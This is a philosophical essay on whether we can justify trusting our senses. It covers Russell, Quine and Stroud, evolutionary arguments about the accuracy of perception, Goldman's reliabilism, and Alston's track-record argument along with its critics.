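In *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth*, Russell (1940) traces doubt about our senses to science itself. He says that we all start from "naïve realism", the view that things are what they seem. We think grass is green and stones are hard. Physicists begin by trusting such observations and arrive at a theory on which the greenness of grass is very different from the greenness we experience. On this theory, a perception is the end of a long causal chain that starts from the object, and it probably resembles the object only in very abstract ways. Russell concludes that someone who seems to be observing a stone is really observing the stone's effects on himself.

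Russell argues that naive realism leads to physics, and that physics, if true, shows that naive realism is false. So if naive realism is true, it is false, and therefore it is false. He says that science "seems to be at war with itself". *Does Physics Lead to Berkeley?* (Nelson, 2009) quotes a passage from his autobiography in which he says that physics had gradually driven him towards a position like that of George Berkeley, who held that there is no matter outside minds.

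The argument works only if naive realism implies physics. Keller and Westphal (2015), in *What Does Russell's Argument Against Naive Realism Prove?*, agree with Hiram McLendon's earlier criticism that Russell's phrase "leads to" is ambiguous. Physicists historically started from naive realism, but a theory can develop out of a false belief that doesn't imply it. They add that Russell knew this, and later held that we can get from observations to physics only with extra assumptions, such as that a continuous chain must connect a cause to its distant effect.

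Keller and Westphal also consider the reverse argument. Physicists could not have discovered that gases expand when heated unless some of their observations had been true, and a physicist reading an instrument has to see that the figure is a 5 and not a 6. If physics presupposes that things are as they seem, and also implies that they are not, then physics refutes itself. Westphal accepts this argument, but Keller rejects it because she thinks physics and naive realism are compatible.

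I don't think physics and our trust in the senses conflict as badly as Russell suggests.

A physicist can decide that roses are not red in the way they look while still trusting her eyes about where an instrument's pointer is. She corrects the senses on one subject by relying on them about another, as we do when we put a ruler against two lines that look unequal. Russell's more worrying claim, that we observe only the effects of objects on ourselves, does not follow from the causal chain between objects and us. On the telephone, we hear a friend even though the sound reaches us through a long chain of electrical signals.

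### Quine's use of science

The American philosopher W. V. Quine accepted that science gives rise to the doubt and saw this as good news. His reply has three steps.

1. The skeptic's reasons for doubting the senses come from science.
2. We may therefore use science to answer the doubt.
3. The question that remains is how human beings get from the stimulation of their senses to their beliefs about the world, which is a question for psychology.

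Quine argued for the first step in *The Roots of Reference* (1974) and a 1975 essay. He thought earlier philosophers had learned from science how little the senses give us, though they believed they had learned it by attending to their own experience. We know from optics that the image on the retina is flat, and from physiology that information about the world reaches us only through impacts on our sense organs. Even the idea of an illusion depends on knowledge of real objects. When a straight stick looks bent in water, we call it an illusion because we know the stick is straight.

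Quine wrote that the skeptic's challenge is to explain how, "if our science were true", we could know it. He thought that someone answering this challenge may clearly make free use of science, and he called the fear of arguing in a circle "needless logical timidity".

Quine (1969) had been more careful in *Epistemology Naturalized*, the essay that made his approach famous. There he agrees that using psychology to validate science defeats the purpose. But this was a problem for the project of deducing the truths of science from sense experience, and he thought that project had already failed, because even a modest generalization covers more cases than anyone has observed. He thought we were no further along than Hume in justifying our beliefs about nature.

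In 1928, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried the less ambitious task of translating statements about physical things into statements about experience. Quine argued that this fails too, because a single statement usually has no consequences for experience on its own. If astronomers predict that a planet will appear in a certain place and it doesn't, they know that something they believed was false, but the mistake could be in the theory of gravity, the measurements or the telescope.

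If we can neither deduce science from experience nor translate it into terms of experience, Quine asked, "Why not settle for psychology?" The psychologist studies how a human being who receives a "meager input", such as patterns of light, eventually produces a "torrential output", a description of the three-dimensional world and its history. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine compared our belief in physical objects with the physicist's belief in molecules. Physicists accept molecules because they make the whole account simpler, although nobody can deduce their existence from the behavior of ordinary things. Similarly, he thought, we accept physical objects because they make sense of the stimulation we receive, although our ancestors did this long before anyone could give reasons for it.

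Quine admitted that this seems circular, because psychology is part of the science that the psychologist is trying to explain. He thought the circularity was harmless because the explanation does not have to be any better than the science it explains. He borrowed the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of us to sailors who must rebuild their ship while afloat, with no dry dock where they could start again.

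Quine took only some skeptical questions seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he dismissed the question of how we know that a completely successful theory describes the world as it really is. If a theory fitted every possible observation, past and future, he saw no sense in which the world could deviate from it. So he would not have accepted that an endless, perfectly consistent experience might still be a dream.

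### Stroud's objection

Barry Stroud argued that Quine's use of science could not answer the skeptic. Stroud (1984), in *Naturalized Epistemology*, a chapter of *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism*, begins with Quine's concession that a skeptic may start from science and use it to argue against science. The skeptic would then be arguing by *reductio ad absurdum*, assuming something and showing that it leads to its own rejection.

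If science is false, our scientific beliefs are not knowledge. If it is true, we can learn from it that our senses receive too little information for us to tell whether the world is as we perceive it, so again we do not know what the world is like. Someone who had reached this conclusion could not reassure himself with facts about light and retinas, because he would have just concluded that nobody knows them. So even though the doubt comes from science, it does not follow that we may use science to remove it.

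In his 1981 reply to Stroud, Quine said that his only criticism of the skeptic was that he was "overreacting". He granted that our predictions might start to go wrong tomorrow and that we might do better by relying on dreams, which would give us reason to doubt even our broadest beliefs about nature. But this has not happened. Stroud answered that the skeptic is not predicting that it will. A person who cannot tell by sight whether a bird is a goldfinch, a goldcrest or a canary is not overreacting when she says that she does not know it is a goldfinch. If our evidence never favors physical objects over the alternatives, the doubt is as reasonable now as it was in the 1630s, and more evidence of the same kind won't help.

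Quine's reply may contain a better point. *Quine's Acquiescence in Skepticism*, a dissertation chapter on the exchange, distinguishes using science after the skeptic's argument has succeeded from using it to show that the argument fails. If the skeptic appeals to illusions, for instance, we can reply with facts about how rare they are and how we detect them. The chapter also reports an objection from Michael Williams, another critic of Quine, that serious skeptics rely on the gap between our evidence and our beliefs rather than on illusions. Quine agrees that this gap exists.

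Stroud's main objection concerns that gap. A psychologist studying a man who says "There is a tree" can see the tree, so she knows he is right, and she can work out how light from the tree led him to say so. She needs both to explain his knowledge. Stroud gives the example of a man who becomes convinced, without counting, that a jar contains 1,417 beans. We might know why he believes it and why there are 1,417 beans, but unless the number of beans had something to do with his belief, we have explained a lucky guess. If a screen hid the tree from the psychologist, she could say what the man believes but not whether he knows it.

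Quine says that all our beliefs about the physical world are a "construction or projection from stimulations", and Stroud asks what happens when the psychologist applies this to her own beliefs. She can look at the tree again, but on Quine's view this gives her only another belief that goes far beyond her evidence. The same is true of her belief that the man has eyes, and even that she has eyes herself. Stroud compares her to someone in total darkness who hears the words "There is a tree" and cannot find out whether they are true. In his view, she can explain another person's knowledge as a projection only if she doesn't think of her own beliefs that way.

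Stroud accepted the scientific study of perception, and he thought that a person who goes into the next room to see whether a book is there checks her belief against the facts. He objected to combining this study with the claim that all our beliefs about the world go far beyond our evidence, because anyone who believes that claim can no longer treat looking as a check.

Quine can escape part of this objection by giving up any claim to validate science. A grammar of English written in English may be excellent even though it would be useless to someone who could not read English. According to *Naturalism and Rationality*, Quine would reply that if the theory of knowledge has to refute skepticism, his program is not theory of knowledge and is no worse for it. But he also called his program "an enlightened persistence" in the original problem, and he can't both set the skeptic's question aside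 and claim to have answered it. *Quine's Acquiescence in Skepticism* concludes that he was a skeptic by traditional standards but not by his own pragmatic ones, and that this would not have worried him.

A defender of Quine might also question whether Stroud demands too much. The psychologist found out that the tree was there by looking, and she never had access to it that was independent of all her own beliefs. If looking was good enough when she explained the man's knowledge, it is not obvious why it can't help to explain hers. Stroud would reply that in the man's case the psychologist was not treating her own view of the tree as a projection. But for Quine a projection is a belief that goes beyond the evidence, and we can have good reasons for such beliefs, as we do for believing in molecules.

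Quine's answer to the skeptic depends on whether a simpler theory is more likely to be true. Stroud argues that if countless theories fit our evidence, our preference for one of them reflects something about us, not the world. Quine can reply that simple theories have served scientists well, but we know this from observations that the skeptic questions. So I think Quine's position is consistent and may satisfy someone who already trusts science, but it gives others no reason to trust science.

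I think the strongest response is to reject the picture of evidence that Quine and the skeptic share. Byrne, in *Skepticism about the Internal World*, examines a skeptical argument based on another passage in Stroud's book. It assumes that if we know we are sitting in a chair, we know it only from evidence about our own experiences. Byrne replies that a dog can know by sight that there is a rabbit behind a tree, although it probably doesn't know that it has experiences. If the dog doesn't need such evidence, neither do we. Even more clearly, we don't need evidence about the stimulation of our nerve endings, which most people know nothing about.

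Stroud partly agrees with this. He points out that an impact on the eye is an event that causes a belief, and that it makes no sense to call one event thin evidence for another. But he thinks that without the talk of evidence, Quine is left with the physiology of perception, which does not address the philosophical problem. Externalists disagree, because they think the right kind of causal connection between a tree and a belief can make the belief knowledge. Stroud later argued against them.

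### Would unreliable senses have survived?

The theory of evolution seems to give us a scientific reason to think that our senses are reliable, which would make Quine's approach more reassuring. Animals that often failed to see predators, or that saw food where there was none, would have left fewer descendants. We descend from the animals that survived, so our senses are probably accurate, at least about things that mattered to our ancestors. Quine suggested in 1969 that evolution could help explain why our habits of generalizing from experience work as well as they do. But he later said that this explanation could not justify those habits, because biologists rely on them to learn about evolution.

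Critics have also denied that selection favors true beliefs, arguing that it favors useful behavior and that mistakes can be useful. A rabbit that runs from every moving shadow will usually be wrong about foxes, but it may live longer than one that waits to make sure. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in 1993 that false beliefs could produce helpful behavior quite generally if they came with suitable desires. He imagined a man who wants to pet a tiger but believes that the best way to do so is to run away from it.

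The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes further and argues that natural selection works against accurate perception. In *Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions* (2010), Mark, Marion and Hoffman studied games in which creatures with different ways of perceiving compete and the more successful ones become more common. They solved some games mathematically and simulated others by computer, assuming very large populations in which any creature could meet any other. They found that creatures with accurate perceptions could die out when competing with creatures that perceived only how useful things were.

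For example, suppose a creature needs a moderate amount of salt, is harmed by too little or too much, and can see only two colors. If it sees red when there is less salt and green when there is more, its perceptions reflect the real quantity, but neither color tells it where to eat. If it sees green for moderate amounts and red for everything else, it cannot tell a little salt from a lot, but it will eat in the right places.

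Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues proved a more general result in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They compared two strategies that receive the same sensory information. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world and makes the choice with the highest fitness in that state. The "fitness-only" strategy considers every state that could have produced the information and makes the choice with the highest fitness on average. If a creature can have *N* different perceptions, the chance that the fitness-only strategy does strictly better is at least (*N* − 3)/(*N* − 1), taken over all possible fitness functions and starting probabilities. This minimum is about 78% for 10 perceptions and about 98% for 100.

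The theorem is a weaker challenge to the reliability of ordinary perception than these numbers make it seem. The "truth" strategy considers only the possibility it judges most likely, so it does badly when a less likely one would be disastrous. The strategy that beats it still uses the probabilities of different states of the world. The calculation also treats all payoffs alike, including ones with no regular relation to anything in the environment, and real animals face a much narrower range.

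Published replies have focused on how few uses perception has in these models. Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argues that Hoffman's conclusion holds only for creatures that respond to simple cues, and that creatures that have to combine different kinds of information to find out what is useful do best by first forming an accurate picture of the world. Berke, Walter-Terrill, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) point out that a stick looks the same whether we want it for a fire or for self-defense. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent purposes increased.

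These replies seem to me stronger on the question of what selection favors. But both sides rely on biology that people learned by using their senses. We believe in natural selection because naturalists looked at fossils, finches and the results of breeding, and remembered or wrote down what they saw. So anyone who argues from evolution that the senses are reliable is already relying on the senses, as Quine acknowledged in the case of generalizing from experience.

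Hoffman has the opposite problem. If our perceptions do not show us the world as it is, it is unclear why we should trust the observations that led us to believe in evolution. Bagwell (2023) argues in *Debunking Interface Theory* that Hoffman's position defeats itself. Hoffman has replied to this kind of objection that he needs only the abstract logic of selection, which applies to anything that varies, reproduces and competes. But that logic alone does not show that human beings are the products of such a process. He could assume the biology in order to reject it, as Quine allowed the skeptic to do, but then he would have to give up his own account of how our senses evolved.

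## Reliabilism and Alston's track-record argument, 1979 to 1993

Quine proposed that we study the causes of our beliefs instead of trying to justify them. Alvin Goldman thought that the causes of a belief determine whether it is justified. His theory, reliabilism, rejects the first step of the skeptic's argument, that a source justifies beliefs only if we have independent reason to think it reliable.

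### Goldman's theory

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) tried to say what makes a belief justified without using terms like "knows" or "has good grounds", which themselves need explaining. He first argued against older proposals. He held that being unable to doubt a belief does not make it justified, since a fanatic may be unable to doubt his religion, and during the Watergate scandal some people may have been so dazzled by the presidency that they could not doubt Nixon's word. He also denied that a belief is justified whenever nobody could hold it and be wrong. Nobody can be wrong in believing a mathematical truth, but someone might believe a very complicated one because of muddled reasoning.

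Goldman thought these proposals failed because they ignored how the person came to hold the belief. He pointed out that the ways of forming beliefs we think well of, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, mostly lead to the truth, while those we think badly of, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, often lead to error. He also thought a belief is better justified when the way it was formed is more reliable. Jones's belief that he has just seen a mountain goat, for example, is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards away than if he caught a glimpse of something in the distance.

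Memory needs separate treatment because it mostly preserves beliefs that we already have. If a woman wrongly believes that she has locked her back door, even a perfect memory will only preserve the mistake. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if the beliefs that come out of it are mostly true when the beliefs that go into it are true. His theory then has two main principles:

1. A belief is justified if it comes directly from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, as perception does not.
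2. A belief is justified if it comes directly from a conditionally reliable process that starts from justified beliefs, as memory and reasoning often do.

So whether a belief is justified depends on its history. If the woman saw herself lock the front door and her memory preserves beliefs well, she is justified that evening in believing that she locked it, even if she has never thought about her memory. Goldman says the same about someone who once had excellent evidence for a belief and has since forgotten the evidence. The belief is still justified, even if the person can no longer defend it.

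On this theory, a source has to be reliable, but the person who uses it does not need any reason to think so. Goldman considered adding such a requirement because of a difficult case. Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, make up a story that he had amnesia when he was seven and later developed false memories of that time. His memories are accurate, but he does not seem to be justified if he goes on believing them despite what his parents told him.

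We could deal with this case by requiring people to have a reliably formed belief that their source is reliable. Goldman rejected this because animals and young children have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, and he thought they surely have justified beliefs. He instead added a weaker condition, which is roughly that the person must have no other reliable process available, such as taking proper account of evidence they already have, that would have led them to give up the belief.

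On Goldman's theory, evidence against a source can take away our justification for trusting it, but a lack of evidence in its favor cannot. Jones's parents gave him evidence that his memories were false. A skeptic who says only that we have no independent reason to trust our memories has given us no evidence against them.

But Goldman did not argue that perception and memory are reliable. He was trying to describe our ordinary standards for justified belief, and he was unsure how to handle a world in which wishful thinking is reliable because a benevolent demon makes most wishes come true. One of his suggestions was that we count beliefs as justified when they come from processes we *believe* to be reliable, whether or not we are right. If so, a skeptic could accept his account of how we use the word "justified" and still ask whether perception and memory are reliable.

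### The track-record argument

Alston took up this question in 1986. He agreed with Reid that it was one of the most basic questions in the theory of knowledge, but disagreed that we can know the answer as a first principle. He thought people who find the reliability of perception self-evident confuse self-evidence with a strong inclination to accept something. In his view, we are justified in believing that perception is reliable only if we have adequate reasons.

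As his example of the goldfinch showed, the obvious reasons for trusting perception all come from perception, including those based on photographs, instruments, successful predictions or other observers. Alston found the same problem in an argument inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein, which says that if perception were not reliable, we could not have a public language and so could not even ask whether it was. He replied that we can't show this just by thinking about it. For all we could tell that way, people might be born speaking a common language. We believe they have to learn it because of what we have observed of human beings.

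Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability uses premises that come from that source. A thermometer is not basic, because we can check it with another one. Sense perception as a whole probably is, and he thought the same was plausible of memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning. Since he expected every good argument for a basic source to have this feature, he studied the simplest one, the track-record argument:

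1. At one time, someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a goldfinch outside the window, and there was one.
2. At another time, someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a tree ahead, and there was one.
3. And so on, through a large and carefully chosen sample, in which 97% of the beliefs were true.
4. Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

Alston made up the figure of 97% for illustration. The other 3% would have to be cases in which a closer look, or a look by someone else, contradicted the first one, because we find out that a perceptual belief was false by using perception again. The figure would therefore measure how well perception agrees with itself. This agreement is informative, since senses that gave us random reports would not agree nearly so often, but senses that always misled all of us in the same way could agree just as often.

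The track-record argument is epistemically circular, because if someone kept asking why we accept its premises, we would eventually have to say that perception is reliable. It is not logically circular, since its conclusion is not one of its premises, which mention only beliefs, goldfinches, trees and the like. Alston traces the epistemic circularity to our situation as human beings, not to the argument's logical form or the meaning of its premises. Creatures who could find out about goldfinches without using senses could give the same argument without any circularity.

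### How a circular argument could justify its conclusion

Most people's first reaction is that an argument like this is worthless. Alston came to the surprising conclusion that it can justify us in believing that perception is reliable. He thought that an argument does this for someone if it meets three requirements:

- The person is justified in believing the premises.
- The premises support the conclusion.
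- Drawing the conclusion would be enough to justify it, even if the person had no justification for it before.

He acknowledged that some philosophers would also require the person to be justified in thinking that the premises support the conclusion, but his reasoning does not depend on this requirement.

The track-record argument meets the second requirement if ordinary generalization from samples is legitimate, but it may fail the other two. If we had to be justified in trusting perception before we could be justified in believing the premises, we would already need justification for the conclusion, so the argument could not provide it. And if every argument for the reliability of perception had this fault, we could never be justified in believing the premises either.

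So the argument depends on what it takes to be justified in a perceptual belief. Alston proposed that a person is justified in believing something if they believe it because that is how things appear to their senses and they have no overriding reasons to the contrary. If this is right, the following steps could justify a birdwatcher in believing that perception is reliable.

1. She seems to see a goldfinch and so believes that there is one. By the principle, she is justified, although she may have no view about whether perception is reliable, or an unjustified one.
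2. She does the same with many other beliefs, keeping count of how many turn out to be true. She is then justified in believing the premises of the track-record argument.
3. These premises support the conclusion that perception is reliable.
4. She draws that conclusion. Since she did not need to be justified in believing it in order to be justified in the premises, the argument has given her a justification that she didn't have before.

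The birdwatcher has relied on perception throughout, but relying on a source is different from being justified in believing that it is reliable. Alston claimed only that circularity does not prevent the argument from working if the principle is true, or if some other true principle lets perception justify beliefs without prior justification for trusting it. He did not claim to have proved the principle. On Goldman's theory, the result is the same as long as perception is in fact reliable. An argument of the same form could justify us in believing that memory is reliable, provided that remembering something can justify a belief in the same way.

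Alston also considered someone who goes through these steps and then notices that she relied on perception to get the premises she used to support the reliability of perception. The procedure may strike her as a charade. Alston thought that she might lose confidence in the argument, but that if she had been justified in her conclusion, her doubts about the procedure would not change this.

### The regress argument

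Some philosophers deny that experience can justify a belief by itself. For example, Laurence BonJour argued in 1978 that a person must also be justified in believing that beliefs based on such experience are generally true. Alston replied that this requirement leads to an endless regress or an arbitrary stopping point.

Suppose that seeming to see a goldfinch is not enough to justify the birdwatcher's belief that she sees one, and that she also needs a justified belief that such experiences are generally accurate. Her experience and this further belief together form a richer condition. But if the experience alone could not justify her without a belief about its reliability, it is unclear why the richer condition could. By the same reasoning, she would also need a justified belief that beliefs formed under the richer condition are generally true, and adding that belief gives a still richer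 condition, which raises the same question. At some point, we have to accept that satisfying some condition is enough, even without a justified belief that the condition is reliable. Alston asked, "But if at some point, why not at the outset?"

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that nothing can justify a belief unless we also justifiably believe that it is reliable. But a critic could impose this requirement on perception alone, and say that our justification for trusting perception does not depend on evidence, so no further support is needed.

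Alston ruled this out because he thought only adequate reasons could justify us in believing that perception is reliable. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, show how his position depends on this assumption. If only arguments can justify us in trusting perception, and every such argument uses perceptual beliefs, then requiring this justification before we can have justified perceptual beliefs would leave us with none. Several philosophers since 2000 have denied the assumption.

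### What we cannot show about our own beliefs

Alston did find that circularity makes it impossible to show that we are justified in believing that perception is reliable while also showing that we are justified in believing every premise we use. Suppose the birdwatcher tries to do this. One of her premises is that there was a goldfinch. To show that she is justified in believing this, she appeals to Alston's principle about appearances, so she has to show that she is justified in believing the principle too. But Alston held that the principle is true only if perception is reliable. She therefore has to show that she is justified in believing that perception is reliable, which is what she set out to show.

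Her argument is now logically circular. Alston called what she wanted "fully reflective justification" and argued that no belief from any source can have it. He compared her to Orpheus, who was allowed to lead his wife out of the underworld but lost her when he looked back.

Alston didn't think this was a victory for the skeptic. His reply depends on the difference between being justified and showing that one is justified. A belief can be justified without anyone showing that it is, and we can show that a particular belief is justified as long as we take something else for granted. He compared this to tying down a belief with a rope. We can tie down any belief as securely as we like, but we can't also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on. Alston would agree with a skeptic who denied only that we could justify all our beliefs at once.

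### Does the conclusion gain any justification?

In *Against epistemic circularity*, Patrick Bondy (2011) argues that epistemically circular arguments never justify their conclusions, even if reliabilism is true. He starts by pointing out that we can give track-record arguments for unreliable sources too, and that these look just as good to the people who use them. In his example, someone with a heavy cold sniffs some milk. It doesn't smell sour, but this gives him no reason to think it is fresh, because sour milk would smell the same to him. Similarly, Bondy thinks, a track record can't give us a reason to trust a source if it would have looked the same for an unreliable one.

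A reliabilist can agree about the milk without accepting the general lesson. Sniffing milk with a blocked nose is an unreliable way to find out whether it is fresh, and this is enough to explain why the belief is not justified. To persuade a reliabilist, Bondy would have to show that drawing conclusions from circular track records is unreliable as well. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, argues that it is:

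1. Some data can justify a belief only if it is not unreasonable to think that, in most situations much like ours in which we had the same data, the belief would be true.
2. Many unreliable sources, such as tea leaves, could give us circular track records in their own favor.
3. This is a strong reason to doubt that most beliefs based on circular track records are true.
4. Nothing outweighs this reason, so a circular track record cannot justify us in believing that a source is reliable.

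Bondy considers the objection that the same reasoning would discredit perception, since people have many hallucinations. He replies that hallucinations are rare compared with accurate perceptions, whereas unreliable sources are not rare compared with reliable ones. This reply is reasonable if we already trust perception. But it is hard to see how anyone could find out that hallucinations are rare without using perception, so Bondy takes for granted much of what Alston's argument was supposed to support.

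Goldman's theory suggests a more serious objection. Goldman judges a way of reasoning by how often it leads from true premises to true conclusions, since nobody can expect true conclusions from false premises. A tea-leaf reader's track record consists largely of false premises, such as that the leaves foretold a wedding and there was a wedding, so her false conclusion that tea-leaf reading is reliable doesn't count against this way of reasoning. When the premises are true and the sample is large and varied, the conclusion that the source is reliable will usually be true. So a track-record argument for perception passes Goldman's test if perception is reliable, and Bondy has to rely on his first step, which a reliabilist can reject.

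Bondy still has a good point about what arguments are for. We use them to find out what is true, and he thinks an argument we cannot tell apart from a bad one does not help us do this. Alston could accept that this makes circular arguments less useful and still hold that they can justify their conclusions.

### Disagreeing about what to trust

Alston never thought a track-record argument could persuade someone who distrusted the senses in practice as well as in theory. It could only lead someone who already relied on perception to believe explicitly that it is reliable.

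Lynch and Silva think that this limitation is more serious than Alston realized. When someone challenges a principle such as "perception is reliable", we can defend it to them only with reasons that they could recognize as reasons. We can't do this if the only arguments for it are circular. Lynch and Silva compare our position to that of people who could never defend their basic moral principles to anyone who questioned them, though they do not conclude that we lack knowledge. In their view, living in a civil society involves being willing to give such reasons at least some of the time.

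They also argue that Alston's view conflicts with plausible principles about blame. They imagine two women, Susan and Sally. Susan forms beliefs by perception as we do. Whenever Sally seems to see something, she believes that it isn't there and that she is in a computer simulation that makes her seem to see it. But she always acts as if it were there, so she gets on perfectly well. The two women look out over a lake, and Sally says that there is no lake but that their misleading experience of one is beautiful.

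They realize that at least one of them must have an unreliable way of forming beliefs. Susan, who has read Alston, gives a track-record argument for hers. Then she notices that Sally could give one too, and that she would have found it convincing if she were Sally. She stops believing that her own perception is reliable. Lynch and Silva argue that the following claims cannot all be true:

- Susan's argument justifies her in believing that her perception is reliable, despite the disagreement.
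- She justifiably believes that she has this justification.
- In a disagreement like this one, a person whose justification for a belief is circular is not to blame for suspending the belief.
- Someone who justifiably believes that they have justification for something is not to blame for believing that they have it.
- Anyone who believes that they have justification for something and still suspends judgment about it is to blame.

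The second, third and fourth claims imply that Susan can believe she has justification and still suspend judgment, without being to blame for either, but the fifth is that she can't. Lynch and Silva think the last four claims are all plausible, so we have a reason to reject the first, which Alston seems committed to.

Alston's best reply may be to reject the third claim as it stands. Susan loses confidence in her perception because Sally's argument looks as good as her own, and for the same reason she should lose confidence that her own argument justified anything. If she does, she no longer believes she has the justification, and the conflict disappears. If she still believes she has it and suspends judgment anyway, she does seem to be at fault, however strange her disagreement with Sally is.

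This reply saves Alston's claim, but it doesn't help Susan much. If there really is a lake, her premises are mostly true and Sally's are mostly false, so only Susan's argument can justify its conclusion. But neither of them can tell from the arguments who is right.

### Alston's complaint and the turn to practice

Alston made a similar complaint in *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993). He still held that if perception is reliable, a circular argument can show that it is. But he now said that this offered his readers "a stone instead of bread", because we could say the same of any practice, even crystal-ball gazing. When we ask whether a source is reliable, we want to separate the sources we can reasonably trust from the rest, and it does not help to know that a reliable source could be shown to be reliable in this way.

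The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on circularity presents this as puzzling, because if the argument shows that perception is reliable, it shows more than that perception could prove itself if it were reliable. The entry explains this by distinguishing between justifying a conclusion and convincing an audience of it. A track-record argument for perception could justify its conclusion without convincing a skeptic.

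This removes the contradiction, but Alston's complaint seems to go further, because a person wondering alone whether to trust her senses is in much the same position as a skeptical audience. In 1986, he thought the argument could reassure a doubter like Descartes. Lynch and Silva quote a 2006 book in which Alston says that this kind of argument won't help anyone who is unsure whether perception is reliable and wants to find out.

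Sosna turns the complaint into a dilemma. If it is easy to be justified in believing the premises of a track-record argument, as it is on Alston's principle, unreliable sources can pass the test too. If justification also requires evidence that the source is reliable, we must be justified in believing the conclusion before we can be justified in believing the premises, and the argument becomes logically circular. Sosna concludes that some of our justification must come from something other than evidence.

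Alston looked for help in practical reasoning instead. He had already developed the idea in *Perceiving God* (1991), mainly in order to defend Christian beliefs based on religious experience. He called an established way of forming beliefs, such as relying on perception, a "doxastic practice", from the Greek word for belief. Alston (1995), in *Reply to Critics*, restates the argument roughly as follows:

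1. We cannot show that any of our basic practices is reliable without circularity.
2. We have no rational alternative to the practices that are firmly established in our society and in our own minds, because we couldn't show that any replacement was better.
3. Anyone who engages in a practice is committed to regarding it as reliable.
4. So it is rational, in practice, to regard these established practices as reliable.

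According to *The Argument for Practical Rationality*, a section of a book by Alvin Plantinga, Alston's conclusion holds without qualification only for practices that do not seriously conflict with themselves or with other practices.

A skeptic can accept all of this. A hiker lost in fog with only an old map may be sensible to follow it, but having no other map is not evidence that this one is accurate. Alston knew this and distinguished the practical rationality of regarding a practice as reliable from the kind of justification that makes a belief likely to be true. His argument may improve on Hume's remark that we can't help believing in bodies, since it gives us a reason to approve of forming beliefs as we do, though the skeptic never objected to our doing so.

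The argument also uses perception and memory, because we need them to find out which practices are established. Alston thought that it might still escape epistemic circularity. In gathering the premises, we assume in practice that perception is reliable, but perhaps not the argument's conclusion, that it is practically rational to rely on perception. Still, he admitted that the argument did not give him a neutral position from which to judge every practice. *Circularity and Stability* similarly argues that he failed to evaluate our sources without presupposing their reliability.

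The emphasis on society is also open to question. In *Practical Rationality and Idiosyncratic Beliefs*, Mullen argues that a practice can be practically rational without being socially established, and that everyone who forms beliefs is practically rational until something counts against them. If so, Sally's private way of interpreting her experiences would start with the same standing as Susan's.

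By 1995, partly because of Plantinga's questions, Alston was "disposed to ditch" the practical argument. He proposed a much simpler view, that we have to start with the practices we are already firmly committed to because there is nothing beyond them to appeal to. We can remove contradictions within and between them, and in extreme cases we may have to give one up. This is close to Quine's picture of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. It allows us to correct a memory by looking at a diary, or to drop a method of prediction that keeps conflicting with what we see. But a set of practices could be free of contradictions and still be unreliable, like Sally's way of perceiving, which never conflicts with anything she sees.

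## Stroud, Sosa and Fumerton: explaining knowledge or presupposing it, 1989 to 2026

Externalists such as Goldman can say that a birdwatcher knows there is a goldfinch as long as her eyes are in fact reliable. Barry Stroud was willing to grant that people can have knowledge in this way, but he objected in *Understanding Human Knowledge in General* (1989) that a philosopher who accepts such a theory still doesn't understand how human beings know anything about the world. He went on to argue about this with Ernest Sosa, an externalist who thought that nothing was missing. Richard Fumerton agreed with Stroud that something was missing but disagreed about what.

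### Explaining all our knowledge at once

We often explain how someone knows one thing by mentioning something else they know. For example, a man knows that his neighbors are at home because he can see their car. Stroud had no objection to such explanations, but they can't explain how we know about physical things in general, because a car is a physical thing. Mattey, in *Skepticism*, a set of lecture notes on the 1989 paper, reports Stroud's example of finding out what someone is thinking by asking a good friend of theirs. This may work well, but it requires knowing what the friend thinks, so it doesn't explain how we know other people's minds.

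Stroud thought that philosophers want to explain all our knowledge of physical things at once, and that they therefore have to start from something we could know without knowing anything about such things. The usual choice is our own experience. A woman can know that it looks to her as though there is a car outside even if there are no cars. The trouble that follows is roughly this:

1. To explain all our knowledge of physical things, we must start from knowledge that includes none of it.
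2. From there, we can reach physical things only if we know of some connection between how things look to us and how they are.
3. Anyone who knows of such a connection already knows something about physical things.
4. So either we use some of the knowledge we were trying to explain, or we never get beyond our own experiences and have to agree with the skeptic.

Stroud denied that this problem has anything to do with certainty, although people sometimes blame it on Descartes's wish to be certain. Someone who wants only reasonable beliefs about cars faces the same difficulty if her reasons include facts about other physical things.

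He also considered the suggestion that we may accept the connection because we could know nothing about the world without it. He replied that this shows only that we need the connection. A traveler who can't board a plane without a passport may still not have one. If we say, as Kant did, that we know of the connection by pure reasoning, we have to explain how we could learn of it that way. Mattey notices that Stroud leaves out one possibility, a principle that takes us beyond our experiences without presupposing any knowledge of physical things. Some more recent replies to the skeptic depend on finding such a principle.

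The same problem arises if we try to explain all our knowledge of the past by what we now seem to remember. We would need to know that seeming to remember something is connected with its having happened, and that is already knowledge of the past.

### The externalist's "if"

An externalist rejects the second step, holding that there has to be a reliable connection between how things look and how they are, but that we don't have to know there is. Stroud agreed that people can know things without knowing that they know them. He mentioned Colin Radford's case of a man who recalls the answer to a question but can't tell whether he is really remembering it. The man seems to know more than he thinks he does.

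Stroud's objection concerns the philosopher who applies the theory to herself, just as his earlier objection to Quine concerned the psychologist who did the same. If she studies only other people, she won't have explained how she knows about the things their beliefs are about. *Lecture Supplement on Barry Stroud's "Understanding Human Knowledge In General"* (Hauptli, 2013) quotes Stroud's remark that human theorists are "part of the subject-matter" of a general theory of human knowledge.

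To illustrate the difficulty, Stroud imagined Descartes as an externalist. This Descartes avoids Arnauld's circle because he doesn't need to prove that God guarantees his clear and distinct perceptions. If God does make such perceptions true, he has all the knowledge he thinks he has, even if he never learns that God exists. But he also wants to understand how he knows things, which requires some reason to accept his theory. Without one, he can say only that if his theory is true, he has knowledge.

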